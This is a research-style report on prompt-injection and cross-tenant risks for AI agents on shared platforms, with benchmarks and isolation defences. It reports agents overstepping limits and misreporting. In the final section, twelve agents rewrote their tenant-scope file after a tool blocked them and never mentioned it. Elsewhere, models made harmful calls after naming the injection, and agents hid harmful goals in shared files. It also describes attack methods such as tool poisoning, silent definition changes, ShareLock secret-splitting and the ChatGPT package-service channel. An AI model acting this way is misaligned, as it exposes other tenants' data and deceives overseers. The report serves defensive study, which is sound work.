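The main experiment used seven tasks, each phrased 100 ways. One malicious description in a catalogue of 9,650 honest tools reached the top five in 95.1% of cases, or 97.3% with the token-by-token version. GPT-4o chose the malicious tool in about 85% of all cases with either version, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose it in 92% and 88%, respectively. In a smaller catalogue of 199 tools, GPT-4o's rates were 96.4% and 91.9%.

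These chat models are old, and newer ones might choose better. But upgrading the chat model would not change the retrieval result, because a separate program does the searching. When set to flag fewer than 1% of honest descriptions, a filter that looked for improbable wording missed 85.7% of the malicious ones from the version based on rewriting, as one would expect with short, fluent descriptions.

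If Birch's agent selects Alder's tool, Alder gets a call with whatever arguments the agent supplies, and Alder's description enters the agent's context, where it can shadow the payment tool. Selection alone doesn't move Birch's money. Shi and colleagues measured whether a description could get chosen, while Wang and colleagues measured what a description could do once the agent had it. Alder would need one description that did both, and wording that helps with one might hurt the other.

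### Changing the definition after approval

An attacker who expects a review can publish a harmless tool and change it later. Willison recounts how Invariant Labs demonstrated this with WhatsApp. The user had connected an agent to a genuine WhatsApp server and to a second server whose tool offered a fact of the day. After the tool was accepted, the second server replaced its definition. The new definition made the agent send the user's next WhatsApp message to the attacker's number, with the message history attached. Long runs of blank space pushed the stolen text off the edge of the confirmation window in Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, so a user who looked before approving would have seen an ordinary greeting.

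The attack combines a definition change with shadowing. It succeeds because nobody compares the new definition with the approved one. *MCPThreatHive* notes that the protocol doesn't tie a description to a fixed version, so a server can pass an audit and behave differently afterwards. Willison complained in 2025 that some applications showed users the original description but did not alert them to changes. Shaikh and Montaruli found in 2026 that none of their twelve configurations compared successive tool lists.

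It is easy to program a check that compares the operator's copy of Alder's description with the approved text, and on a shared platform one such check can protect every customer. Pinning the approved text wouldn't stop Alder's server from changing its behaviour while the description stays the same.

*When the Manual Lies* (2026), a benchmark of older models, suggests that agents scrutinise instructions from a familiar tool less than those from a newly introduced one. An attacker might therefore gain more by breaking into an established publisher's server than by registering a new tool.

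Liu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *ShareLock*, combine a later update with a way of hiding the instruction from reviewers. They split it across several tools using Shamir's threshold scheme, a standard method from cryptography for dividing a secret into shares. The scheme treats the secret as a number s and picks a random curve

f(x) = s + a₁x + a₂x² + … + aₜ₋₁xᵗ⁻¹

in which each share is one point on the curve. Any t points determine the whole curve and so reveal s, which is its value at x = 0. Any smaller number of points fits every possible s equally well. (The arithmetic wraps around at a fixed prime number, which makes this exactly true.) If t is 2, for instance, the curve is a straight line. Two points fix the line, but a single point could lie on a line through any value of s.

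In ShareLock, each tool's description contains a harmless-looking share of a malicious instruction. A reviewer who examines fewer than t shares can't recover the instruction by any analysis. A later server update adds a trigger that gets the agent to combine the shares. Liu and colleagues report that the attack had an average success rate above 90% across four multi-tool scenarios and two MCP clients, and was detected less often than single-tool attacks.

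The secrecy covers the shares but not the trigger, which arrives as new text, so an operator that reviews every update has a chance to question it. The attack also needs t shares in one context, so it should be harder against a host that loads only a few definitions at a time.

### Results on models from 2026

Shaikh and Montaruli tested 18 models between 22 and 24 July 2026. Each agent could use an honest server, with five tools for handling files and web requests, and a malicious one with poisoned tools. The researchers planted a secret in the agent's files and set up a web server to record anything that reached the attacker's address. Every combination of 12 framework configurations, 18 models and 45 scenarios gave 9,720 runs, of which 9,215 produced a verdict. The attacks succeeded in 22.9% of those, but the models differed enormously:

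| Model | Successful attacks | Runs with a verdict | Attack success rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Fable 5 | 2 | 465 | 0.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8 | 530 | 1.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10 | 527 | 1.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 44 | 354 | 12.4% |
| GLM-5 | 129 | 530 | 24.3% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 233 | 533 | 43.7% |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 245 | 493 | 49.7% |

It is no longer safe to assume that more capable models are easier to attack. The older studies found that they often were, because they followed instructions more faithfully. Anthropic's newer models failed far less often than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which failed 14.5% of the time, but Mistral's failure rate rose from 21.6% for Mistral Large 2 to 43.7% for its successor. Shaikh and Montaruli think the most likely explanation is how much effort each developer puts into training against such attacks.

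The 22.9% success rate measures how often agents did something the attacker wanted. The web server received the planted secret in 255 runs, or 2.8% of those with a verdict, which is a minimum for complete thefts in this set-up. In another 487 runs, it recorded contact from the agent but not the secret. The remaining successes were mostly calls to tools on the malicious server, which recorded the calls but didn't send anything on.

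In four of its ten failures, Claude Sonnet 5 described the text as a prompt injection but still made the harmful call.

Even the best results could understate the risk to Birch, because the 45 scenarios were fixed in advance and nobody rewrote them to defeat a particular model. Li and colleagues' results for DeepSeek-V3 show how much rewriting can matter, at least on an older model. Claude Fable 5's 0.4% rate applies only to an attacker who doesn't adapt, though the model might also withstand one who does.

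Small differences in test design can also outweigh differences between models. In *When the Manual Lies*, attacks on GPT-4o succeeded nearly every time. In *MCP Pitfall Lab* (2026), tool poisoning succeeded against the same model in 25.1% of 215 runs. A rate from one benchmark is a poor guide to the rate on a platform with different tools and instructions.

### How often the tool reaches Birch at all

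Most of these experiments start with the malicious tool already in the agent's context. Alder can't start there. The chance that its tool causes a wrong payment in a given session is a product of four chances, each of which assumes that the earlier steps have happened:

P(harm) = P(listed) × P(in context) × P(model follows it) × P(payment goes through)

*MCPTox* and *MCP-ITP* estimate the third factor. Shaikh and Montaruli's experiment also covers part of the fourth, because their agents could actually send data. None of these experiments includes a second customer, an operator who reviews registrations, or an administrator who chooses tools, so a 20% attack success rate in one of them doesn't mean that a fifth of a platform's customers are at risk.

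The second factor depends mostly on how the operator sets up the catalogue. If Birch's administrator has to enable each tool, the factor is zero until they enable Alder's converter. Tool search can reduce the factor further if it covers only the tools Birch has enabled, unless the attacker has written the tool's description to match payment requests in general.

If the platform instead searches the whole catalogue, any publisher's text can compete for a place in Birch's context, and an attacker doesn't have to persuade any customer to install anything. ToolHijacker's retrieval results suggest that a determined publisher can get its text retrieved for a chosen task more than 95% of the time. Shi and colleagues tested only four retrievers, though, and a platform that also ranked tools by reputation or past use might be harder to manipulate.

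Suppose that one tenant in a thousand would enable Alder's converter by hand. If a search over the whole catalogue returned it for nearly every tenant who made a suitable request, the number of exposed tenants would rise almost a thousandfold. Replacing GPT-5.5 with Claude Fable 5 would not offset that increase, because it would cut the attack success rate only about thirtyfold, going by Shaikh and Montaruli's figures.

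Such a search also breaks the non-interference goal for tenants who haven't enabled a tool, even if every publisher is honest. The retriever passes on only the top k tools, so when Alder's converter enters that group, another tool drops out. Birch's model then receives a different context, and may act differently, because Alder registered its converter.

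## Routes through tool results, memory and shared services

Most of the text that Birch's agent reads arrives while the agent is working, too late for any review at registration. It comes from tool results, messages from other agents, notes saved from earlier jobs, and the platform's internal services. Alder may be able to write some of it even if Birch never enables Alder's tool.

### Tool results

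A tool that works as intended can still return malicious instructions. In June 2025, the security company Cato Networks demonstrated this with Jira Service Management, an Atlassian product for handling support tickets. Cato's researchers posed as an outsider and filed a ticket containing instructions for an AI model. When a support engineer asked an AI assistant to deal with the ticket, the assistant fetched it through Atlassian's MCP server and followed the instructions with the engineer's permissions. It then copied internal data into the ticket, where the outsider could read it.

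Atlassian's server returned the ticket as designed, so checking the server's publisher or description would have revealed nothing wrong. The attack crossed a boundary within one Atlassian customer's account, between the customer's staff and the outsiders who write to them.

On a shared platform, though, the outsider may be another tenant. Suppose Alder sells Birch a subscription and sends an invoice. The invoice reaches Birch's agent through the operator's invoice reader, whether or not Birch has enabled the currency converter. Controls on tool registration don't cover this route, because Alder is acting as a supplier.

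Malicious instructions seem to work about as well in tool results as in tool descriptions. In *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, Paul and Nandy (2026) built a pipeline of six agents that analyses company filings and tried 14 kinds of attack on it, with 50 texts each. Instructions hidden in a retrieved document succeeded in 48% of attempts. Those in a response from an outside service succeeded in 44% and those in a tool's description in 42%, a difference of one success in 50.

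All three rates are high estimates because Paul and Nandy used models from 2024, reported only the highest of three models' rates for each attack, and rewrote texts that failed in early rounds. The similarity between the rates is more informative than their level, since the same procedure produced them all.

A tool result can also lead an agent into the wrong account when there is no attack. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) describes a retail benchmark altered so that one lookup matched two customers. When the lookup returned the wrong customer first, agents changed that customer's account and disclosed its data. When the lookup left out the second match or gave only the number of matches, many agents acted on the record they could see.

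Showing every match reduced both harms, but even a partly masked list revealed the other customer's street name. A better lookup took the user's street as an argument and compared it with the records on the server. Agents then completed nearly as many tasks as when only one customer matched, and a truthful user could not trigger either harm. The lookup would still answer anyone who knew the right street, so a real service would also need a proper login. Both customers belonged to one shop, but Birch's agent could face the same problem with a tool that searches several tenants' records.

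### Messages between agents

Many platforms divide a job among several agents, each with its own instructions and tools. Because the agents pass text to one another, an instruction in an invoice that one agent reads can reach another agent in a message that appears to come from a trusted part of the system.

In November 2025, the security company AppOmni described a prompt-injection attack on ServiceNow, a platform that companies use to handle IT requests and other internal work. By default, ServiceNow's agents could find and call other agents in the same team. AppOmni planted text in a record that a harmless agent would later read. The text caused that agent to call a more powerful one, which could read and change records that the person who planted the text could not access. The attack worked even with ServiceNow's prompt-injection protection switched on.

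ServiceNow replied that the agents were behaving as intended, and it updated its documentation. The reply has some merit, because agents must be able to call one another to share a job, and these agents stayed within the permissions of the user who had started it. But someone with fewer rights chose what the agents did within those permissions, which is the confused deputy problem again. The attack crossed privilege levels inside one company, and AppOmni's finding doesn't show one ServiceNow customer attacking another.

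Paul and Nandy also measured this route, and found an average success rate of 31% across four attacks carried in messages between agents. Four of the six agents acted outside their permitted role under at least one of the 14 attacks, even though their instructions told them to reject unauthorised requests. All six agents worked for the same organisation, so this experiment also tested privilege boundaries rather than tenant boundaries.

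Paul and Nandy's main defence for messages is a cryptographic signature. Each agent signs what it sends and attaches a record of which agents contributed to it, and the receiving agent sets aside anything unsigned. They report that this defence cut the attack success rate from 31% to 2.8%.

It's hard to see how signatures alone could produce the improvement. In the most successful of the four attacks, a compromised agent puts instructions in its own output, which it would sign with its own valid key. A signature proves which agent sent a message, but the instructions in it may have come from a document the agent had just read. The record of contributors may explain more of the improvement, but the experiment tested the two measures only together.

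Paul and Nandy report an overall attack success rate of 4.2% with all four of their defences running, though their figures for the four attack categories average about 3.2% when weighted by the number of attacks in each. Both rates are low, but they come from a fixed set of attack texts, and Paul and Nandy warn that an attacker who adapts might do better.

An injection may spread between agents even if they don't exchange messages. *When Prompts Control Robots* (2026) tested LLaMAR, a system that by default sends all its robots' observations to a language model in a single call and gets back actions for each robot. When an attacker's text appeared only in the observations of a robot called Alice, the other robot, Bob, acted on it in 60% of runs in one phase of the experiment and 100% in another. Giving each robot a separate call stopped the text from spreading this way, but didn't stop a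 robot from following text in its own observations.

Those percentages are rough because each condition had only five runs. The arrangement resembles summarising twenty customers' support tickets in a single run, where one customer's ticket could affect the summary of another's without any agent passing it on.

Alder could also replace its converter with an agent. Birch's agent would then ask a question and receive an answer in ordinary language. The operator would have to treat that answer as a more dangerous tool result, because the operator could no longer require Alder to return only a number.

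### Stored memory

An agent's memory is a collection of notes that the program running the agent saves after one job and searches before the next. If the operator keeps all customers' notes in one collection, a search on behalf of one customer can return a note that another customer's agent saved.

*No Attacker Needed* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined agents that serve several users from shared stored state. It found that harmless interactions alone can leak information from one user to another, according to the summary in *Kernel-Managed Shared Memory for System-Wide Personalization* (2026).

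*A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes MemLeak, a related set of experiments that Mudgal and colleagues ran with invented users. They traced the leak to a search that covered all users' entries at once. Any one of three changes stopped it: keeping a separate store for each user, filtering entries by owner, or checking each entry's owner before passing it to the model.

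A leaked note doesn't always do harm, because the agent may ignore it. So, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Credential Is It?*, separated the two questions using AppWorld, a simulated set of apps with 99 users whose accounts an agent can log into and change. They put all 763 logins from the users' histories into one shared memory. They then tracked three events: another user's login reaching the agent's prompt (E), the agent acting in that user's account (B), and a lasting change to the account (S). The chance of harm is

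P(S) = P(E) × P(B | E) × P(S | B)

This holds exactly in AppWorld because an agent can get another user's login only from its prompt and can change that user's records only by logging in as them. It would miss some harm on a system where users share documents or message each other.

In the main set-up, searching the shared notes returned another user's login for 84.7% of the apps that a task required. Across 54 ways of writing and searching the notes, the figure ranged from 28.9% to 99.6%, and only splitting the store by user reduced it to zero.

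The second factor was usually very small. DeepSeek Flash never acted in the wrong account in 60 runs when the notes described past jobs. When the notes presented the logins as facts about the current user, it acted in the wrong account in three of 60 runs, and Claude Sonnet 5 did so in none of 30.

So and colleagues then built a much harder test. They removed the user's own login for one app, put another user's working login in its place, and worded it as the user's own record. All seven models they tested used the wrong login in most runs, from 28 to 33 out of 35. DeepSeek Flash used it in 31 and changed the other user's account in 10, so with exposure certain, the chance of harm was

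1 × 31/35 × 10/31 = 10/35, or about 29%

Some of these errors would be easy to miss. In 29 runs, an agent passed AppWorld's official check for the task while using somebody else's account. In one of these runs, DeepSeek Flash bought the right earbuds with another user's saved card and passed all nine tests.

Two changes nearly eliminated the problem. When the user's own login was also in memory, DeepSeek Flash's errors fell from 31 of 35 runs to one, and Claude Sonnet 5's fell from 31 to none. Naming the owner in the sentence that recorded each login helped even when the user's own login was missing. With otherwise identical notes, So and colleagues found that adding names reduced misuse from 92 of 305 paired runs to one.

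The position and wording of the name affected how often agents made errors. A label at the end of the line reduced Grok 4.7's errors from 28 to none in 35 runs, but Claude Sonnet 5's only from 31 to 28. The most effective wording also led agents to complete three to five fewer of the 35 tasks when memory held only the user's own logins.

Owner names in notes offer little protection against someone who can write false ones. When the notes named the current user as the owner of someone else's login, DeepSeek Flash used that login in 13 of 35 runs with one wording and 32 of 35 with another. Claude Sonnet 5 used it in 19 and 30. If Alder could write to a memory that Birch's agent reads, it could put Birch's name on a false account number. The program should therefore take the owner's name from the authenticated login of whoever saved the note.

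So and colleagues treat owner names as a second layer behind access control. Their hard test shows what can go wrong but not how often, because they made the wrong login the only one available and wrote most of the notes from templates.

An attacker could also try to cause the leak. Gaire and colleagues describe a tenant who words a query so that its numerical representation is close to that of another tenant's data. A search that doesn't properly separate tenants then returns a private document.

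Disabling the memory feature may not stop agents from passing harmful goals to later agents. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* describes an experiment in which researchers gave agents harmful goals through their system prompts. The agents could save those goals for a later agent to pursue, even one running on a different model. When the researchers switched off the memory feature, some agents left the goals in shared files instead.

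### The case for sharing memory

Separate stores prevent this kind of leak. An operator might still combine them because customers often have similar tasks, and an agent with no shared memory has to learn each one from scratch.

*Learning from Others, Acting for You* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes ShareMem, a system designed to keep the benefit of shared memory without mixing up users' requirements. ShareMem stores two kinds of note. Preferences record what a particular user wants and stay with that user. Experiences record how to do a type of task and which preferences to look up while doing it.

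After a job, a language model updates the user's own collection of experiences. A further step merges the accepted changes into a shared pool, with instructions to replace user-specific details with general placeholders. Before the next job, the program ranks the user's experiences together with the shared ones and gives the agent up to five. The agent fills in the details from the current user's preferences, and ordinary code prevents it from searching other users' preferences.

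Hu and colleagues tested ShareMem with four models on three benchmarks. The gains were largest overall with Qwen 3.6-27B, which scored as follows on a scale of 0 to 100:

| Benchmark | No memory | User's own memory | Own memory plus shared experiences |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Mind2Web (steps on websites) | 36.9 | 43.1 | 47.2 |
| VitaBench 2.0 (deliveries, shopping and travel) | 7.0 | 26.9 | 29.1 |
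| MemoryCode (following a user's coding rules) | 2.6 | 66.4 | 69.3 |

For the other three models, sharing added a modest 2.4 to 3.8 points on Mind2Web, 1.3 to 2.5 on VitaBench, and 0.2 to 1.4 on MemoryCode. On VitaBench and MemoryCode, most of the improvement came from the user's own memory, which an operator can provide without sharing anything.

Sharing looked more valuable on Mind2Web, partly because the test excluded the user's own earlier experience of the same website. A new tenant has no such experience, but Birch would after a year of paying the same suppliers. Hu and colleagues also found that sharing helps most when a user has little relevant experience.

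They also tested a version that let agents see other users' preferences. With every model, its average score was below ShareMem's on both benchmarks that involved preferences. Pooling everything is therefore a poor choice even if all the users are honest.

Sharing procedures is risky on a platform whose tenants don't trust each other, because procedures are what an attacker most wants to share. Alder's agent could save an experience in which foreign invoices always go through a particular settlement service. ShareMem would protect Birch's preferences but could still pass that procedure to Birch's agent. The instruction to remove specific details might lead to an account number being removed, but it relies on a language model that is reading the attacker's text.

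On VitaBench, ShareMem learned only from tasks that earned full marks. A commercial platform has no such scoring for most jobs, and an attacker could complete a job correctly while recording a harmful way to do it. The three benchmarks measure how well agents perform for honest users, so they don't show how much damage a hostile contributor could do.

A gain of a few points may well justify a shared pool among employees of one company, the setting Hu and colleagues use to introduce the idea. The trade-off is much worse for an accountancy whose agent can send money and would be learning from strangers.

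### The package service behind ChatGPT

Even tenants with separate tools, contexts and memories usually share some internal services. On 8 September 2026, the security group Check Point Research published *The Shared Clipboard Inside the Sandbox*, in which Alexey Bukhteyev described a hidden channel between ChatGPT accounts.

ChatGPT runs code in containers, closed environments meant to be separate for each account. The containers had no direct internet access, but code often needs software packages from outside, so OpenAI let every container fetch them through one internal service running JFrog Artifactory.

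That service can attach name-value properties to a stored file. ilsoftware.it's *ChatGPT, un canale nascosto permetteva di sottrarre dati tra account* explains that the containers' credentials let them change some of these properties as well as read them. Check Point wrote a property from one account and read it from another. According to TechRadar's *A worrying ChatGPT bug let strangers read Gmail messages*, data too large for one property could be sent in pieces.

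The attack used this channel in both directions:

1. The attacker gets a first instruction into the victim's session. It makes ChatGPT check the package service for further commands.
2. From another account, the attacker writes a command into a file's properties.
3. The victim sends an ordinary message. ChatGPT answers it, but also fetches the command and carries it out with the victim's permissions.
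4. ChatGPT writes the result into the properties, and the attacker's session collects it.

In its demonstration, Check Point obtained email data from the victim's connected Gmail account. The victim saw a normal answer. Mynavi News' *ChatGPTを悪用して他人のGmailを秘密裏に閲覧、OpenAIが対策を実施* (2026) reports that a small "Talked to Gmail" label also appeared, but only after ChatGPT had read the email.

An attacker couldn't read a victim's mail without first getting a malicious instruction into the victim's ChatGPT session. eSecurity Planet's *ChatGPT Flaw Let Attackers Secretly Hijack a Victim's AI Session* (2026) lists three ways this could happen: the victim could paste in a malicious prompt, open a shared conversation that contained it, or use a custom GPT with the instruction hidden in its configuration. A custom GPT is a version of ChatGPT that one user sets up and others can use.

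Once the attacker had injected the first instruction, the package service let them send new commands without planting more text, so they could decide what to steal after the injection had worked. It also gave them a way to get data out without an outside server.

OpenAI shut down the internal service involved, which closed this path but didn't make ChatGPT immune to the first instruction. Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* had already described, in March 2026, a different way out of the same code-running environment, to the public internet. Finding two hidden exits within six months suggests that operators shouldn't assume they know them all.

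This attack is the closest in this section to a cross-tenant prompt injection on a commercial service. One account's text put instructions into another account's session, which carried them out with its owner's permissions. As with Alder's converter, one customer publishes the custom GPT and another chooses to use it. However, this was a demonstration by researchers, and the published text delivered only the first instruction.

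Check Point also claims a link to the July 2026 compromise of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. According to medianet's *Sicherheitslücke in ChatGPT entdeckt* (2026), the company says that it had demonstrated the weakness before the activity that led to that incident, and that both cases originated in the same internal service. OpenAI attributed the Hugging Face attack to its own agents, so even if Check Point is right, the incident isn't an example of one customer attacking another.

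Birch's operator might have a similar channel in its package service, its job queue or its logs. Any place where Alder's agent can write and Birch's can read could carry commands, even if nobody designed it for messages. The ChatGPT containers only needed to fetch packages, so read-only credentials would have closed that channel.

### Leaks without an injection

A bug in Asana's MCP server broke the isolation between tenants without anyone having to trick a model. Asana, which makes project management software, launched the server in May 2025 so that customers' AI applications could work with their Asana data. In early June, it discovered the bug, which could have exposed some of one organisation's data to other organisations using the server. About 1,000 customers were affected, and Asana kept the server offline until mid-June.

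Asana attributed the exposure to a flaw in the server's logic but didn't publish a detailed cause. Explanations involving a cache or a particular missing permission check go beyond what the company stated.

A leak like this can also lead to an injection. If a server accidentally gives Birch's agent a task description that Alder wrote, it violates Alder's privacy, and Birch's agent reads any instructions in the description.

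A shared key-value cache can leak information between tenants, but it can't carry instructions. As a model reads a prompt, it calculates numbers, called keys and values, for each token. The software that runs the model can save these and reuse them when another request begins with exactly the same text. *I Know What You Asked* (Wu et al., 2025), which Gaire and colleagues discuss, showed that sharing this cache between tenants can reveal their prompts.

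The leak arises because the software can handle a request sooner if the start of that request is already in the cache. Alder could guess how one of Birch's prompts begins, submit the guess, and look for signs that the text was already cached. By extending a correct guess a little at a time, Alder could recover more of the prompt.

Alder can't use the cache to add a word to Birch's context. The saved numbers apply only to text that Birch's request already contains, and they match what the model would otherwise have recalculated. The non-interference goal for Birch concerns what its agent does, so a platform could meet that goal and still have this leak. Giving each tenant a separate cache would prevent the leak, but the model would have to repeat some calculations.

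Failing to clear a machine's memory between customers is a different fault. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) warns that fragments of one tenant's prompt can remain in a graphics processor's memory and be exposed to the next tenant. It also describes a worker, the program that handles a session, which keeps temporary notes from one session and includes them in the next. In the second case, the leftover text enters the new session's context, along with any instructions it contains. If the same worker serves Alder and then Birch, the operator has to clear those notes between jobs, even on a platform that offers its agents no long-term memory.

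## Fixing the tenant's identity outside the model

Some attacks only work if the agent fetches the wrong customer's records. An operator can block these by having ordinary code decide whose data a tool call can access. The code identifies the customer from the user's login, which text in the context can't change, so the block works even if the model follows every malicious instruction it reads.

Amazon Web Services recommended this approach in August 2024 in *Implementing tenant isolation using Agents for Amazon Bedrock in a multi-tenant environment*. It describes language models as unfit to handle tenant identity, partly because a prompt injection could change it. It advises developers to pass the tenant's identity only between predictable programs and to give the model data that already belongs to the right tenant.

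### Two versions of one tool

Suppose that 40 of Birch's clients keep their books on the platform. Each is a tenant of its own and has given the same Birch accountant access. The accountant is now working on client 7's books with the agent's help. The operator could write the agent's invoice lookup in either of two ways:

- `get_invoices(client_id, status)`
- `get_invoices(status)`

In the first version, the model fills in the client number, and the server checks that the accountant is allowed to see that client, as ordinary software would. Baig and colleagues point out that this check is enough only if nobody can influence the number without changing the program or stealing the login, which isn't true of an agent.

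Now suppose that Alder's tool description presents looking up client 12's unpaid invoices as a normal step in converting euros, and that the model follows it:

| Step | Tool with a client argument | Tool without one |
|---|---|---|
| Call the model writes | `get_invoices(12, "unpaid")` | `get_invoices("unpaid")` |
| How the server picks the client | Takes 12 from the call and confirms that the accountant has access | Takes 7 from the accountant's session |
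| Records returned | Client 12's | Client 7's |

The injection works on the model with both tools. With the first, client 12's figures enter the context, and the agent might include them in client 7's report or pass them to Alder's converter. The second tool has no field for a client number, so the model can't use it to request client 12's figures, and the server rejects any call that adds one.

Other arguments can let the model choose the tenant again if the server builds them into a database query. A free-form filter, for example, could contain a condition that names another tenant. Baig and colleagues tried four such conditions on their system, and each query still returned only the permitted tenant's records. Their code puts the whole condition in brackets and applies the tenant filter separately, so an "or" inside the brackets can't extend the search to other tenants.

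The program also needs to store the tenant's identity where the model can't write to it. Vercel's agent software has a separate store for values such as user permissions, which a tool's code can read without them appearing in the prompt. Microsoft's *Implement tenant context propagation and data isolation* recommends reading the tenant's identity from the login and attaching it to every database query, storage request and call to another agent, because a single step that drops it can cause a leak.

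### How far one injection reaches

Baig and colleagues express the danger of the first version as a formula. Let E(p) be the set of tenants that person p's login covers, and let Rows(t) be tenant t's records. A successful injection can then reach

Reachable(p) = ⋃ Rows(t), taken over every t in E(p)

An injection can reach everything the login covers, however small the current job. If each of the accountant's 40 clients has 500 invoices, one injection can reach all 20,000, although the job for client 7 needs at most 500.

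Removing the client argument cuts the figure to 500 only if the session is limited to client 7. Baig and colleagues' formal goal doesn't require that limit, because it allows records from any tenant the login covers. A tool that had no client argument and filtered by the accountant's whole login would meet the goal while returning all 40 clients' invoices at once.

Their design gives users with several tenants an earlier tool that lists the permitted tenants, and the server checks the selection. If the model makes that selection, an injection can change it and make all 20,000 invoices accessible again. It would be safer for the accountant to pick the client on a screen and for the login service to issue a token that covers only that client.

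This inconveniences honest users. An accountant who wants to compare two clients would need a separate comparison tool or two sessions.

### From the login to the database

Baig and colleagues built their design for a hotel-management system in which each hotel is a tenant. The design starts with tools that have no tenant argument and adds four more protections.

The system reads each request's scope, the set of tenants it may touch, from a signed token. When a user logs in, the identity provider lists the user's tenants in the token and signs it with a private key. The server verifies the signature with the matching public key, so nobody can add a tenant to the token without invalidating it. The gateway in front of the server also deletes any separate identity claim the caller sends.

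The server can misread the list even when the signature is valid. An early version of the hotel system accepted digits from any script, so group names that looked different to an administrator could give access to the same hotel. The current version accepts only the digits 0 to 9. In a later test, the deployed server rejected all seven bad requests, including ones with expired, unsigned or altered tokens. The researchers didn't test whether it would accept a valid token.

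The next protection is to filter data by tenant below the tools. If each tool had to add its own tenant filter, 30 tools using 20 tables would give programmers up to 600 chances to forget one, and each mistake could leak data without causing an error. An operator can put the filter in the database, where the tools' account can read only filtered views of the tables, or require all queries to go through shared code that always adds the filter.

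Both arrangements prevent forgotten filters, but only the database would also refuse queries from other code that opens its own connection. With shared code, those queries would bypass it and expose every tenant's records. The hotel system uses shared code, and Baig and colleagues tested the database version only on a local copy.

Wherever the filter sits, it has to cover every table in a query, including those the hotels share, such as the guest registry. The system automatically adds the tenant condition to each joined table. It also checks the user's role before it builds the query, so a junior employee can't use a sensitive tool even for their own hotel. These role checks apply to whole tools, not to rows or columns.

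The last protection is a single function that masks personal data in every result. It hides telephone numbers and email addresses and reduces dates of birth to a year. In a random sample of 500 records, no complete telephone number or email address got through. The function leaves guests' names visible because hotel staff need them. It recognises sensitive data by the name of the database column, so it could miss a telephone number typed into a notes field.

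A login that covers many tenants can also slow the system. With the shared-code filter, a test query took about 1.1 seconds for 10 hotels but 10 seconds for 15, because the database switched to a less efficient search method. With the database's own filter, the query took 1.5 seconds for 20 hotels. The accountant's login for 40 clients would be well past the point where the shared-code filter slowed down, which gives Birch another reason to want single-client sessions.

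Reusing database connections would save time, but a reused connection can keep the previous user's scope. A correct query then returns the wrong tenant's records, and nothing in the log looks unusual. Baig and colleagues opened a new connection for every request to avoid this, which added 638 milliseconds over their network. They now think reusing connections and resetting the scope each time is worth reconsidering.

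Cloud services offer similar protections. AWS's *Propagate user authorization context in AI agents with Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* describes an agent whose own account can't read the customer database. For each request, the agent exchanges the user's signed token for temporary credentials that last 15 minutes and work only for that user's part of the table. The database service enforces the limit, so a hijacked agent can't use those credentials to read the rest of the table.

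In August 2026, AWS added a related control for agents' stored notes. Operators can limit each caller to the parts of memory that match the caller's login token, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Memory now supports fine-grained access control* (2026).

### The 373-trial experiment

Baig and colleagues tested whether removing the tenant argument made a difference with real agents. In each trial, an agent did a hotel task for a user whose login covered three hotels but who was working on one of them. The researchers compared three arrangements:

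- **Hotel argument:** the agent could name a hotel, and the server checked that the user's login covered it.
- **No hotel argument:** the server took the hotel from the session.
- **Hotel argument and written rule:** the agent could name a hotel, but its instructions told it never to retrieve another hotel's data.

The researchers used eight model configurations from five providers. Some agents called the tools through MCP and others through a command line. The two methods gave the same enforcement decision in all 27 cases they compared.

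A trial counted as a leak if any tool result contained a record from one of the other two hotels. The researchers determined this from the server's log rather than the agent's account of its actions.

In 130 trials, the user made a normal-sounding request to compare the hotel's figures with another's. The table gives the number of trials that leaked:

| Model | Hotel argument | No hotel argument | Argument and written rule |
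|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 5 | 18 of 18 | 0 of 13 | 0 of 18 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 3 of 3 | 1 of 13 | Not tested |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3 of 3 | 11 of 13 | Not tested |
| Qwen3 4B and Llama 3.2 3B | 2 of 2 | 0 of 2 | Not tested |
| Three GPT-5.6 models | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| **Total** | **26 of 41** | **12 of 56** | **0 of 33** |

When the tool had a hotel argument, 26 of the 41 agents tried to read another hotel's data, and the server let all 26 do so. The server's check worked each time, because the user's login covered that hotel. Some agents questioned whether the access was authorised and then supplied the figures anyway.

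Without the argument, no call through the tool returned another hotel's records in any of the 56 trials. At least 24 agents tried to get them. More may have tried, because an agent using MCP can't write a valid call that names another hotel, so an attempt may leave no trace. The 12 leaks in this column happened outside the tool, when agents changed the stored scope.

The evidence that the written rule works comes from one model. Claude Opus 5 leaked in all 18 trials without the rule and in none of 18 with it. The GPT-5.6 models refused the request even without the rule, so their 15 trials don't show whether it helped. Nobody tested the rule on GPT-5.4-mini or Gemini 3.1 Pro. Even with the 33 trials combined, the true leak rate could be as high as 10%.

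Another 240 trials used open attacks, half with a fake system directive and half with an instruction hidden in a guest's note. With the hotel argument, 46 of 132 trials leaked. GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.1 Pro both obeyed every fake directive, but Gemini followed the hidden instruction in nine of 18 trials and GPT-5.4-mini in none of 18. A model's resistance to one attack therefore does not reliably predict its resistance to another.

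None of the 108 attacks on the other two arrangements succeeded, which Baig and colleagues count in favour of removing the argument. This is weak evidence, because all 108 trials used Claude Opus 5 or a GPT-5.6 model, which had refused the same attacks when the hotel argument was present. The comparison requests are a better test because some of the models given them did try to read the other hotel's data.

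The remaining three trials were harmless controls. Three of the four researchers work for the company that runs the hotel system, and they tested only that system, so the exact rates may not carry over to other platforms. The main result depends less on the rates, because a server that takes the tenant from the session will ignore the model's choice on any platform, provided the agent can't change the session.

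### How twelve agents got around the tool

Some agents could run commands on the computer as well as use the hotel tools, so they could reach the plain text file that held their scope. In 12 trials, the agent changed its scope after the tool blocked its request for another hotel's data, then called the tool again. It wrote a new scope file in five of these trials and edited the existing one in the other seven. The agents never mentioned the change in their answers to the user.

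The user had asked only for a comparison, and nobody had told the agents to tamper with the file. The first detector looked for agents that used a different file, so it found the five new files and missed the seven edits. The researchers found all 12 cases only by checking which hotel was active at each call.

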